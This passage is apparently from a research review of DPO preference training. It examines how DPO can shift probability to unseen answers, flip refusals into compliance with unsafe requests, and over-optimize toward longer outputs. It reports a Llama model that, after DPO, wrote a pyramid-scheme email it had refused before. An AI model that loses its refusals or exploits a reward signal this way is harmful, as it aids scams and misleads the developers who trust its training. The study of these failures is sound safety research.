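Rafailov and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the margin isn't even positive. A prompt has three possible answers. The dataset compares the first two answers twice, with opposite labels, and never includes the third.

A degenerate optimum doesn't require a large margin. If the reference model treats the first two answers equally, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy does too, at a margin of 0. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) meets this condition. According to the paper, so does (0, 0, 1), which always gives the unseen answer. The ratio of two zero probabilities is undefined, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) is a minimum, and its first two probabilities can be arbitrarily small as long as they stay equal.

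This example also shows that training may not reach an optimal policy. The reference model already has a margin of 0, so the gradient is zero at the first step and DPO leaves the policy unchanged, even though the policy that always gives the unseen answer is optimal.

The paper generalizes the example with some linear algebra. List every possible combination of prompt and answer, and represent each comparison as a vector *q* with +1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Represent the policy as the vector log π − log π_ref over the same list. Every log-ratio margin is then an inner product, and the loss becomes

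$$\sum_i g\Big(\beta\, q_i^{\top}\big(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

where *g* is the logistic, squared or hinge function. Stack the comparison vectors into a matrix *Q*. A vector *u* is in the null space of *Q* if *Qu* = 0, and adding such a vector to log π doesn't change any margin. The matrix has one row per comparison and one column per possible answer, so its null space is huge.

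The proof starts from any policy that minimizes the loss. It adds a vector from the null space that makes at least one answer in the data less probable, then restores the total probability to 1 by assigning the missing probability to unseen answers. The margins do not change, so the new policy also minimizes the loss. Repeating this with other vectors gives infinitely many minima that assign probability to out-of-distribution answers.

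Rafailov and colleagues list two conditions for their result. The first is that every prompt has some unseen answer, which is nearly always true. The second is that the null space includes a nonzero vector that involves only answers in the data. The second condition always holds, because every comparison vector contains one +1 and one −1, so adding the same amount to the log-probability of every answer in the data leaves all the margins unchanged. This shift is the common multiplier that Jiang and colleagues describe, expressed in vectors. Rafailov and colleagues describe the second condition as harder to satisfy and use the contradictory labels to meet it. The labels aren't needed for that, but they do give the example a finite optimum.

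More comparisons remove some of this freedom by linking previously separate answers, but the common multiplier remains undetermined as long as any answer is missing from the data. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 would fix the multiplier only if the comparisons linked every possible answer.

### An experiment with a small tree

Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether training ends up at such solutions when a model shares parameters between answers. They built a tree with three actions available at every state and sequences three actions long, which gives 27 possible sequences. Choosing an action stands for writing a token. The tree is small enough that they could compute the probability of every sequence at each stage of training, which nobody can do for a language model.

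The policy was a recurrent neural network, which computes each step's probabilities from the steps before it. The researchers first trained it on three example sequences and then on a single preference between two of them. They compared DPO with the squared loss (IPO) and the hinge loss (SLiC), each at beta values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability onto sequences outside the preference pair, mostly onto a few of them. The probability of the sequences in the pair often fell considerably. The trends were similar for all three values of beta. DPO's results were erratic. In one plot it seems able to keep much of the probability on the preferred sequence, but three further runs with the same settings differed from one another. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem is underconstrained and that different runs find different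 solutions.

The experiment is good evidence that a network with shared parameters can drift to unseen sequences without any pressure toward an infinite margin, because IPO and SLiC have finite targets. It is weaker evidence of a pull toward any particular extreme, because repeated DPO runs did not converge on the same strange sequences, as they should have if the loss favoured them. The experiment also used a single preference pair, which is far less data than developers normally have, as the paper acknowledges.

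The paper offers a second explanation that sounds more like maximization. A model's score for each possible next token can be read as an estimate of how good it would be to continue with it. The value of a position in the text is then a kind of average over all possible next tokens, including ones that never occur there in the data. As beta decreases from large to small values, this shifts from near the ordinary average, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, to near the maximum.

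Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 1% and the trained model wrongly assigns it a value of 1, while the only other token has a value of 0. The position's value is 0.02 if beta is 1, 0.54 if beta is 0.1 and 0.95 if beta is 0.01. When beta is small, a single overestimated token can therefore largely determine the position's value. This could explain why errors about unseen text are more harmful at small values of beta. However, the maximum is part of the arithmetic that turns scores into probabilities, and neither the model nor the training procedure searches for high-value tokens.

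### Permitting an extreme and seeking one

Arbital's distinction between edge instantiation and "mere ambiguity in the instructions" helps to sort these cases. Edge instantiation is a systematic tendency for the *highest-scoring* solution to be extreme, and Arbital gives the smiley faces as an example. If the instructions were merely ambiguous, many things would count as a smile, and a random choice among them would happen to be a surprising one.

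By this standard, the optima in the theorems are cases of ambiguity. For a prompt with 1,000 possible answers and one preference pair, a policy drawn at random from all the optima would give the preferred answer a probability of about 0.1% on average, because that answer is one of 999 that the loss allows. Nearly all the probability would be on unseen answers, even though none of them would have scored higher than the preferred one by any measure.

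One check is to add a very slight preference for staying near the reference model. A slight penalty for unusual outcomes would hardly deter someone who wants as many smiling faces as possible, because making the faces tiny yields vastly more of them. In the example with contradictory labels, even the slightest penalty on KL divergence rules out the policy that always gives the unseen answer, since the reference model does equally well on the loss with zero divergence. The bag-of-words case is similar. At a log-ratio margin of 8, the collapsed policy has a KL divergence of 2.0 from the reference model, compared with 0.8 for the policy that gives "a b" a probability of 25%, so any such penalty would favour the second policy, which is the better one.

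A good defense of the comparison draws on Arbital's point that even when an agent accepts any "good enough" plan, another stage of the process can still lead it to choose the flood. Gradient descent's bias toward small weight changes could have the same effect. In the bag-of-words case, the loss permits both policies, and training selects the collapsed one by a criterion unrelated to the quality of answers.

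This reply works for the bag-of-words model, where the same bias leads to the same kind of exaggerated text for every pair of answers that share most of their words. It fails as a general claim about preference losses, because when every answer has its own parameter, the bias toward small changes makes the preferred answer more probable and does not change the score of any unseen answer. The third premise is therefore false of the loss alone, but it can be true of a loss combined with a particular way of sharing parameters. A language model shares parameters in a far more complicated way than either toy model, so experiments are needed to find out how often it collapses.

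## Degenerate and out-of-distribution outputs in trained models

After preference training, language models sometimes move toward answers that nobody marked as preferred. Some comply with harmful requests that they used to refuse, and others write answers far longer than those in the data. Whether such an output resembles edge instantiation depends more on how it relates to the preferences in the data than on how bad it is.

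### What would separate the two readings

If a model edge-instantiated its training objective, its answers should exaggerate traits that the preferred training answers shared, beyond the level found in the training data. If raters slightly favoured politeness, for example, its answers would become grovelling. The answers should become more extreme as the margin grows, and runs with different random seeds should reach much the same extreme. The strongest evidence would be a separate reward model, trained on the same pairs, that scores the strange answers above the preferred ones, since the strange answers would then fit the recorded preferences better than anything in the data.

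If a degenerate output is a side effect of how the network computes probabilities rather than a case of edge instantiation, it might be incoherent or mean the opposite of the preferred answer. The output would depend on how the particular model represents words, or on which outputs already had high probability, so two models trained on the same pair could fail in different ways. The problem might also appear while the margin is small and disappear with further training.

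Neither pattern shows by itself that the unbounded margin is to blame. That requires a comparison with a loss that has a finite target.

### One prompt and one-token answers

Likelihood displacement occurs when the probability of preferred answers falls while the preference loss improves. It is commonly observed, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it. Early explanations included limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, long answers, and the supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

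In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) removed most of these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked whether the model would say it. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a random prompt, with beta set to 0.1. They repeated this up to ten times for each pair of answer tokens and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

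| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

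The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to other spellings of the preferred token, such as lowercase "yes", which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that meant the opposite, a shift Razin and colleagues call catastrophic.

The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, which may not be the fall at the end of training. The paper's appendix lists the tokens that gained the most probability at three points in training, and it shows that the shift to opposite meanings was brief. In OLMo-1B, five steps of training to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 40 percentage points. After 25 steps, no form of "yes" was among the top three gainers in any run, and a lower-case "no" had gained 90 points. In Llama-3-8B,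 "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were each among the top gainers in one run out of five after five steps. By step 25, "Sure" itself was among them in every run.

Because there was only one pair and the loss fell at every step, the margin must have been larger at step 25 than at step 5. The shift to the opposite meaning therefore disappeared as the margin grew, which is the reverse of what the worry about unbounded margins predicts. This is only partly reassuring, because ordinary training shows the model each pair once or a few times, so the early shift may last.

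### How "Yes" can gain from a comparison without it

Razin and colleagues trace the shift to geometry. A language model summarizes the text so far as a vector *h*, the hidden embedding, and has another vector *W* for each token, its unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves *h* along the difference between their vectors. For any other token *z*, the paper shows that

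$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle + \text{a term that is the same for every } z$$

As a made-up example, suppose each word has one coordinate for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−1, 2) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1), so the disagreement cancels and only a reduction in emphasis remains, which favors "Yes", the least emphatic of the three. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Never" and 5% on "Yes", moving *h* by three units along this difference puts 54% on "Yes" and 46% on "No". The DPO margin is then only 0.3 at a beta of 0.1.

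Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which pushes "No" up directly, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. But the cancellation does occur in Gemma-2B, where the difference between "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it.

The comparison with edge instantiation has some support, because "Yes" lies further than "No" along the line leading away from "Never" and is in that sense an extreme, much like the text "a a" in the bag-of-words model. However, raters who prefer "No" to "Never" don't want less emphasis regardless of meaning, and they would not prefer "Yes" to both. The extreme also depends on the model. When Razin and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, the shift to opposite meanings disappeared in OLMo-1B and Llama-3-8B but not in Gemma-2B. The shift therefore looks more like a side effect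 of representation than a property of the preferences.

### Refusals that turn into compliance

The same paper's most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two models that already refused most unsafe requests. They generated two answers to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and used a judge model to mark refusals as preferred. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs.

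One pass of DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Before training, the Llama model twice refused to write an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email afterwards.

The training set had about 370 prompts and each batch had 32, so the damage took only about a dozen updates. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, which may have made it worse. Still, a dozen updates give a margin little opportunity to grow toward infinity.

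For longer answers, they predict displacement with a similarity measure based on hidden embeddings. If *H_w* and *H_l* are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly. The measure was tested by training three models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Without exception, the preferred answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

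They then kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Training on these raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Most of the discarded high-scoring pairs consisted of two refusals or two harmful answers, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates.

These models lost the refusal behaviour that training was supposed to strengthen, whereas an optimizer that pushed refusal to an extreme would refuse harmless requests too. The result is therefore nearly the opposite of edge instantiation. It may also be more dangerous, because developers looking for exaggerated versions of the behaviour they rewarded would not be looking for its loss.

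The failure does not require an infinite optimal margin, since experiments with IPO, whose loss has a finite target, gave similar results. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and "Yes" was again among the outputs that gained probability. In the safety experiment, refusal rates dropped again, and the average log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 73 for the Gemma model and 66 for the Llama model, compared with 59 and 48 under DPO.

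The comparison is less decisive than it seems because the bound was probably too loose to matter. Razin and colleagues set IPO's coefficient to 0.01, which puts the target log-ratio margin at 50, the same as a DPO margin of 5 at a beta of 0.1. In the one-prompt runs, training with larger coefficients barely changed the log-probabilities, so a tight bound might have prevented the damage, but perhaps only by preventing most of the learning.

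### Answers that are nearly identical

According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), Pal and colleagues had already shown in their 2024 paper on the Smaug models that DPO can cause displacement, lowering the probability of preferred answers, especially when the two completions are similar. They measured similarity by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other.

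The softmax offers one reason why DPO could make a correct word less likely in the preferred answer. Suppose two solutions to a sum differ in one number, which is followed in both by the word "apples". The model might give "apples" a probability of 99% after the right number and 90% after the wrong one. DPO tries to raise the word's probability after the right number and lower it after the wrong one. The upward push on the word's score is proportional to 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, and the downward push to 1 − 0.90, or 0.10. If the model represents the two contexts in almost the same way, the downward push outweighs the upward one in both, and "apples" becomes less likely even after the right number.

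Razin and colleagues tested edit distance on UltraFeedback and found that it didn't predict displacement. The preferred answers became more likely in almost every group, however small the edit distance. But the answers in that dataset come from several models, so few pairs are likely to be as close as two solutions that differ in one number. The test shows that edit distance is a poor general measure, but it doesn't refute the claim about near-identical pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites both papers for the link between displacement and similar answers, and describes the relevant similarity as model-dependent.

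### Falls in likelihood that do no harm

The probability of the preferred answers can fall as an ordinary consequence of learning. Rafailov and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble samples from it. Their average implicit reward is then roughly −β times the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, measured over the reference model's answers. KL divergence is never negative, so almost any change to the model lowers this average.

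For example, suppose the reference model gives two good answers a probability of 50% each, and training shifts them to 80% and 20%. Their average log-probability falls by 0.22, even though no probability has moved to a bad answer.

Rafailov and colleagues compared this fall in likelihood with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the dataset. As the likelihoods fell, quality first rose and then declined. They conclude that falling likelihoods aren't always a problem and are even necessary for improvement under the usual procedure.

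*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a stronger version of the argument, that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the preferred answers. This holds only if those answers resemble the reference model's own. When Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer written by other models, the average log-probability of the refusals rose by 55 for the Gemma model and 25 for the Llama model. With their filtered data, by contrast, refusal rates improved even though the preferred answers' log-probability fell by 46 and 28, respectively.

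A fall in an answer's probability sometimes corrects a mistake. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a DPO step makes an answer more likely if the answer's true chance of winning exceeds the chance that the model implies. If an answer wins 60% of its comparisons but the model implies 90%, lowering its probability is correct.

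Pushing rejected answers down may also be part of why DPO works. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* separated the half of the gradient that raises preferred answers from the half that lowers rejected ones. The lowering half had no clear effect on the model's final behaviour within the training distribution, but it influenced behaviour outside that distribution later in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.

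A falling likelihood is therefore poor evidence for either reading unless we know which answers gained the probability. Razin and colleagues note that preference training has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement is probably benign in many of those cases.

### The squeezing effect

In 2024, Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described a more specific pattern, which they called the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of an answer that is already unlikely moves probability from nearly all other answers to the one that was most likely.

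The effect follows from the softmax. A gradient step of size η that lowers a rejected token's log-probability changes the score *s* of each token by

$$\Delta s_{\text{rejected}} = -\eta\,(1-p_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \Delta s_z = +\eta\, p_z \ \text{ for every other token } z$$

so the most probable token gets the largest boost. The table shows the result of one step with η = 1 on four tokens.

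| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68% | 44% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 44% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, yet A gains eight points, mostly from B and C. Pushing down A spreads its probability over the others. This explains why rejected answers sampled from the model itself cause less squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes this point about training on fresh samples. In a test reported there, the model was first trained to make the rejected answers more likely, and its confidence in other answers then decayed more slowly during DPO.

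When every answer had its own parameter, the upward and downward pushes cancelled for unseen answers. In text, they cancel only while the preferred and rejected answers share a context. After the answers diverge, each later context in the rejected answer gets a downward push with no matching upward push, and shared parameters can spread the squeezing to other prompts.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* also connects squeezing with language models' tendency to repeat themselves. This repetition looks like the bag-of-words model's "a a" but has a different cause. The bag-of-words model repeats "a" because the data reward that token, whereas squeezing favours whatever was already likely under the model. Reversing the labels would distinguish the two causes, because an exaggerated preference should then switch to a different token, while squeezing would often settle on the same one.

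The open-ended margin more plausibly contributes to this effect than to any other described so far. The downward push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it stays close to full strength even when the token is nearly impossible, and only the pair's gradient weight reduces it. If the rejected answer has become 22,000 times less likely and the preferred one hasn't changed, the log-ratio margin is 10. With beta at 0.1, the gradient weight is then still 0.27, more than half its starting value. IPO would have stopped widening the margin at a log-ratio of 5.

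Research on models that handle both images and text supports this. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. The loss on such a pair is small, but DPO often doesn't reduce the pair's weight enough to suppress its gradient. The paper describes this as a failure to regulate one part of the gradient rather than an inherent flaw in preference training.

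*ACPO* (2026) tracked the implicit rewards of both answers in a similar setting. The preferred answer's reward rose at first, then declined markedly after step 1,000, while the rejected answer's reward also fell. This decline came late, unlike the brief shifts in the one-prompt experiments, so continued pressure could have caused it.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to downward updates that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. This explanation also relies on the mechanics of training and involves no preference for the token that gains probability.

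### Answers that grow longer

The best candidate for edge instantiation is more ordinary and concerns length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on a dialogue dataset and a summary dataset. Raters slightly favoured longer responses in both. The preferred dialogue answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. The preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2.

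The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and many were well outside the data's range of lengths. The data's slight preference for longer answers thus became a large one in the output, and weakening the constraint with a smaller beta made the answers longer still. This meets two of the criteria for edge instantiation.

Park and colleagues also found that length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the implicit reward on the model's own answers, but little or none of it on answers from the dataset. They see this as the counterpart of a policy exploiting a reward model on unfamiliar text.

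But part of that correlation is automatic. The implicit reward of a text is a sum over its tokens. On text that the trained model generates, each token adds a positive amount on average, because the model tends to generate tokens whose probability training has raised. If the average is 0.02 before multiplying by beta, a 100-token answer gets 2 and a 200-token answer gets 4. Any model that differs from its reference should therefore show some of this correlation, whether or not its training rewarded length.

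The loss formula could also cause some of the growth in length, because a longer preferred answer needs a smaller change per token to produce the same margin. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length, and its modified version shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance. If the shorter answers are better, the extra length was not simply what raters wanted.

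Rafailov and colleagues extended the length measurements to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the weakest model than in the larger ones, and more when the model had stayed closer to its reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features. According to Arbital, edge instantiation should become more severe as agents become more capable. This trend is the opposite, although results from three small models are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

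They also tried Park and colleagues' remedy, which adds a length penalty to the training objective. The penalty kept answers shorter but did not prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse. This resembles the cauldron agent, which moves to a nearby extreme after a patch. But the same result would occur if length had never been the main cause of the decline in quality, and the experiment doesn't identify any new feature that the model exaggerated instead.

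### DPO against reinforcement learning

The largest model in this group of experiments failed in a way that neither length nor any other rewarded feature explains. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples answers from the model and scores them. One test used CodeLlama-34B and competitive programming problems. For DPO, the researchers paired correct and incorrect programs from the dataset.

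| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

A problem counts as solved if one of ten submitted programs, chosen from 1,000 attempts, passes the hidden tests. After one pass through the data, the DPO model solved no problems, and Xu and colleagues saw "many meaningless code snippets" in its output. The training data favored correct programs, and meaningless code isn't an extreme form of correctness. Squeezing is a plausible explanation, since the rejected programs came from the dataset rather than the model, but they didn't test it.

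Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between DPO and PPO to DPO's bias toward out-of-distribution answers. In a small test with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 11% to 23%, even though that answer was missing from the data. PPO's reward model also overrated some missing answers, but PPO kept them rare because its KL penalty applies to the answers the language model generates.

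The programming comparison doesn't isolate this bias because PPO learned from its own attempts, with rewards from the actual test cases, while DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs. Iterative DPO, which generates and labels new answers between rounds, did slightly better than ordinary DPO but still much worse than supervised fine-tuning.

In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment with Llama-2-7B, DPO's results depended heavily on the training data. A general instruction-following model trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning it on safe answers from the same dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and also removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised it to 80.8%. Removing pairs with two safe answers as well raised it to 95.8% but made the model considerably less helpful. PPO reached 99.5%.

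They describe the removed pairs as noisy or controversial. Razin and colleagues' explanation fits too, since the pairs that lowered refusal rates in their experiments were of the same type. The loss was the same throughout, so its unbounded margin can't account for the difference between 55.4% and 95.8%.

Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, reaching 99.9% after three rounds, but its answers were much less helpful. More rounds don't always help. When Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with some label noise in *TPMM-DPO*, quality peaked in the second round and dropped in the third.

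### Sorting the findings

Measured against the criteria for edge instantiation, only one of the main findings comes close:

| Finding | Relation to what the data favoured | Likely mechanism | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" gains when training prefers "No" over "Never" | Opposite | Geometry of token vectors | Side effect |
| Refusals turn into compliance | Opposite | Similar hidden embeddings | Side effect |
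| Probability moves to tokens that were already likely | Unrelated | Softmax and unlikely rejected answers | Side effect that open-ended pressure can prolong |
| Code becomes meaningless | Unrelated | Possibly squeezing | Side effect |
| Answers become much longer | Same direction, beyond the data | Biased preferences and a reward that adds up over tokens | Edge instantiation, in a mild form |

Two experiments would help settle why DPO produces overlong answers. The first would train a separate reward model on the same preference pairs and use it to score the overlong answers against the preferred ones. If the overlong answers scored higher, the recorded preferences would favour them, whereas lower scores would mean that DPO itself had caused the extra length. The second would train models with DPO and IPO to the same average margin and compare the lengths of their answers. A difference that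 appeared only at larger DPO margins would point to the open-ended part of the loss as the cause.

The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of experiments on much larger models. CodeLlama-34B dates from 2023, and most of the other experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Later studies mainly refine the explanations or extend them to models that also process images. The drop in refusals and the growth in output length could both be different in a much larger model. Reliance on length decreased between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, but this is only weak evidence of how larger models would behave.

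## Early stopping and small epoch counts as the working limit

The argument's second premise is that training continues long enough for the lack of an optimum to matter. Developers seldom make more than a few passes through their preference data, and the opposing view relies on this. But a short run is reassuring only if it keeps margins modest and modest margins are safe.

### How long developers train

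*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's reward model "tends to overfit after a single epoch". At first it overfitted even within one epoch. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so a prompt with nine answers yielded 36 comparisons, with each answer appearing in eight of them. The researchers initially shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, so the model trained on the same answers repeatedly in a single pass. Processing all of a prompt's comparisons in one update solved the problem. An epoch count therefore means little unless we know how often the same answers recur within an epoch.

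DPO runs can be similarly short. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tested one to three epochs of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter chat model and used three for the final version. The table compares that version with the Pythia models that Rafailov and colleagues trained in 2024 and with the Llama model that Fu and Xue put through repeated rounds of DPO in 2026.

| Model | Preference pairs | Passes | Pairs per update | Beta | Updates in total |
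|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64,000 | 3 | 32 | 0.1 | about 6,000 |
| Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | 92,000 | 1 | 128 | seven values | about 720 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12,000 per round | 1 in each of 3 rounds | 8 | 0.1 | about 4,500 |

All these runs had a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of the rate Tunstall and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. The runs also used no weight decay, so only their length and the small learning rate limited how far Zephyr's weights could move.

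### The margin that the labels support

How often labelers agree gives a rough idea of how large a margin should be. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, about 84% of labelers would prefer the same response in each pair, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. The logistic loss would then be lowest at a margin of about 1.6.

In the single-pair model of gradient flow, the margin passes 1.6 after about 6 units of time and reaches 5 after 152. Training 25 times too long would therefore leave the model predicting 99% agreement instead of 84%. That is badly overconfident, but the margin is still far from infinite. Because the margin grows only logarithmically, training for twice the ideal time adds less than 0.7 to it. This tolerance depends on the gradient fading as the margin grows, and Adam can partly cancel that fading.

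Making only one pass also changes the problem that training solves. The model hasn't fit a pair's label before training on it, so on average each update lowers the loss on new pairs. Disagreement between judges then has the same effect as collecting many labels for each pair. If 84% of judges prefer a certain kind of answer, about one new pair in six lowers the margin, and on average updates stop increasing it at about 1.6.

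The optimal margin is infinite because the model is fitted to a fixed set of labels, and training moves the margin toward infinity mainly by repeating pairs. But when judges never disagree, such as on whether a sum is correct, new pairs also always push the margin in the same direction.

### Quality can peak within the first epoch

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO and similar methods over-optimize as reinforcement learning against a reward model does. They used Reddit posts with short summaries for supervised fine-tuning and then for one epoch of preference training. They tried three losses (DPO's logistic loss, IPO's squared loss and SLiC's hinge loss), seven values of beta and three model sizes. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries. The researchers randomized the order of each pair because GPT-4 tends to favor one position.

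Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. A smaller beta permits a larger divergence, so loosening the constraint beyond some point made the summaries worse. During training, runs with a loose constraint also peaked after about 25% of the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept rising. A quarter of an epoch is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

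A win rate measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so one dip would be weak evidence. But the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes, and it also appeared on dialogue data with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier research on separate reward models:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

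Here *a* and *b* are fitted constants, and *R* peaks where log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. If *R* measures the gain over the reference model, the gain falls to zero when *d* reaches *e* times its value at the peak, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence there. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the formula, so the fit doesn't show why quality declines.

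The 1B model moved much further from its reference than the 6.9B model under the same settings, and it began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none with IPO. This trend with size, like the trend in reliance on length, is the opposite of what Arbital's account predicts.

These results show that a short run doesn't guarantee a good model, but they are weak evidence against the unbounded margin in particular. In the first quarter of an epoch, training hasn't yet returned to any pair. Researchers who judged such summaries agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, according to the InstructGPT paper, so the loss on new pairs should have a finite optimum at a margin of about 1.6. (Some summaries may appear in several pairs, as in OpenAI's rankings, so training may not have been entirely free of repetition.)

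At a beta of 0.01, a margin of 1.6 requires a log-ratio margin of 160. Although this target is finite, a loosely constrained model could deteriorate long before reaching it.

The comparison between losses partly supports this explanation. In these experiments, SLiC stopped rewarding larger margins once the DPO margin reached 1, yet it performed much like DPO. IPO also had a target of 1, but it kept the model closer to its reference and over-optimized less. If the decline came mainly from the logistic loss rewarding ever-larger margins, SLiC should have helped as well.

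Stopping training early should at least limit excess answer length, which is the best candidate for edge instantiation among the known failures. Rafailov and colleagues cite Park and colleagues' finding that DPO models' answers kept getting longer throughout training, even after their win rate stopped improving.

### Three epochs without visible harm

Zephyr was trained for much longer. After one epoch of DPO, the model ordered its training pairs perfectly, which Tunstall and colleagues describe as strong overfitting. A perfect ordering requires only that every margin be positive, so we can't infer from it how large the margins were. But it does mean that no wrongly ordered pairs remained to limit the other margins. If open-ended pressure did harm quickly, the next two epochs should have made the model worse, but its results improved.

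The model's scores rose with more epochs of DPO. After one epoch, it scored 7.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, and its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 86.1% of the time on AlpacaEval. The final version, trained for three epochs, reached 7.34 and 90.6%.

The sum of the learning rates over a run gives a rough upper limit on how far each weight can move, because Adam and RMSProp, the optimizer in the Pythia experiments, both rescale the gradients. By this measure, Zephyr's weights could move about five times as far as a Pythia model's could in a full epoch, and nearly thirty times as far as a Pythia model's could by the time the loosely constrained runs peaked. The amount of training is evidently a poor guide to when quality will fall. The studies also differ in model, data, task and beta, so we can't tell which difference kept Zephyr's quality from falling.

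In the Zephyr experiments, extending DPO made the model worse when supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one epoch. Without supervised fine-tuning, one epoch of DPO produced a model that scored only 4.76 on MT-Bench. In an example from Tunstall and colleagues, this model answers a riddle correctly and then writes a string of empty conversation turns.

The choice of judge also weakens the result. Tunstall and colleagues built their preference pairs from answers rated by GPT-4, which also judged both benchmarks. They warn that GPT-4 favors wordy answers and models distilled from it. Edge instantiation would lead us to expect a model that exaggerates GPT-4's preferences, and such a model would have scored well on these benchmarks. The high scores therefore rule out a general collapse but not this subtler failure.

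### Why stopping early can help

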